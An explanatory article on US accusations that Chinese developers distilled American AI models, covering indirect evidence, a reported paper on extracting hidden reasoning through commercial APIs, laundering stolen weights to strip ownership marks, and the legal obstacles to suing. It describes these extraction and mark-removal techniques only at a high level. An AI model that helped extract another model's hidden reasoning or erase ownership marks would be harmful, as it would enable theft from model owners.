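A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The effect of the new safeguards gives some indirect evidence of distillation. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios predicts that distilled models may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Seven months later, two people told Reuters that Z.ai would miss its November target for GLM-5.5, its next large model, and one of them partly blamed tougher safeguards. If losing access delays a model, the developer must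 have been getting something useful from that access.

However, the delay doesn't show how much. New US rules on renting computing power abroad took effect on 19 November and could delay the model further. A direct measurement would compare a model trained on answers from American models with the same model trained without them, and only the developers have the data to do that.

### Similar behaviour

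Anthropic's February post does not compare Claude's behaviour with that of the accused companies' models. The "behavioral fingerprinting" it mentions is a search for suspicious patterns in API traffic, not a fingerprint of a model. Comparing the models could help connect the queries to a student, but Rawat and colleagues found that such tests can identify the wrong teacher.

According to the technology news site The Stack, the 2026 paper "Stolen Thoughts" presents a way to recover hidden reasoning from commercial models through their APIs. The Stack reports that the research suggested Moonshot may have obtained American models' reasoning, and that it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The method shows that a developer could have obtained the reasoning, but connecting it to a particular model takes separate evidence.

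### No verified mark

None of these accusations relies on an ownership mark verified in a distilled copy, and none describes a thief distilling stolen weights to hide their origin. Alleged theft of AI secrets has reached the courts, however. Axios notes that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer accused of sharing stolen AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has laundered a model. If laundering works, it removes the mark that would have revealed it, and the launderer has every reason to keep quiet. An owner who does find a mark may also stay silent, because publishing the secret inputs would help others to remove the mark, and announcing a theft of weights would embarrass the company. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that at least one case has occurred, and a 10 percent chance that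 such a case would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower the first figure only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7} = 27.8 \text{ percent}.$$

Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark on 14 August 2026, after the three distillation campaigns it described in February and the May-to-July exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, so a student model trained on those answers has no such watermark to inherit.

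### What a court would need

The Reuters article notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distil their own models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. Google calls unauthorised distillation of Gemini a breach of its terms and says it may take legal action. According to Osmonbekov (2026), US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation as of June.

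A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A contract claim could proceed without such a definition, but the model's owner would have to show that the accused company had accepted the terms, which may be difficult if a reseller opened the accounts. The owner would also have to show that the company used the model's answers to train a competing model, which account records alone cannot establish.

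A trade-secret claim under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The act does not count reverse engineering as improper in itself. A defendant could also argue that a company doesn't keep its model's answers secret if it sells them to millions of customers. Hidden reasoning and stolen weights fit the definition of a trade secret better than answers do.

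If the weights were stolen, the main difficulty would be tracing the student model to them. Training records would be the most direct proof, but a court can order a company to hand them over only if it has jurisdiction over the company. An owner who relied on a mark or fingerprint instead would need an expert to explain the test, and US federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit such testimony.
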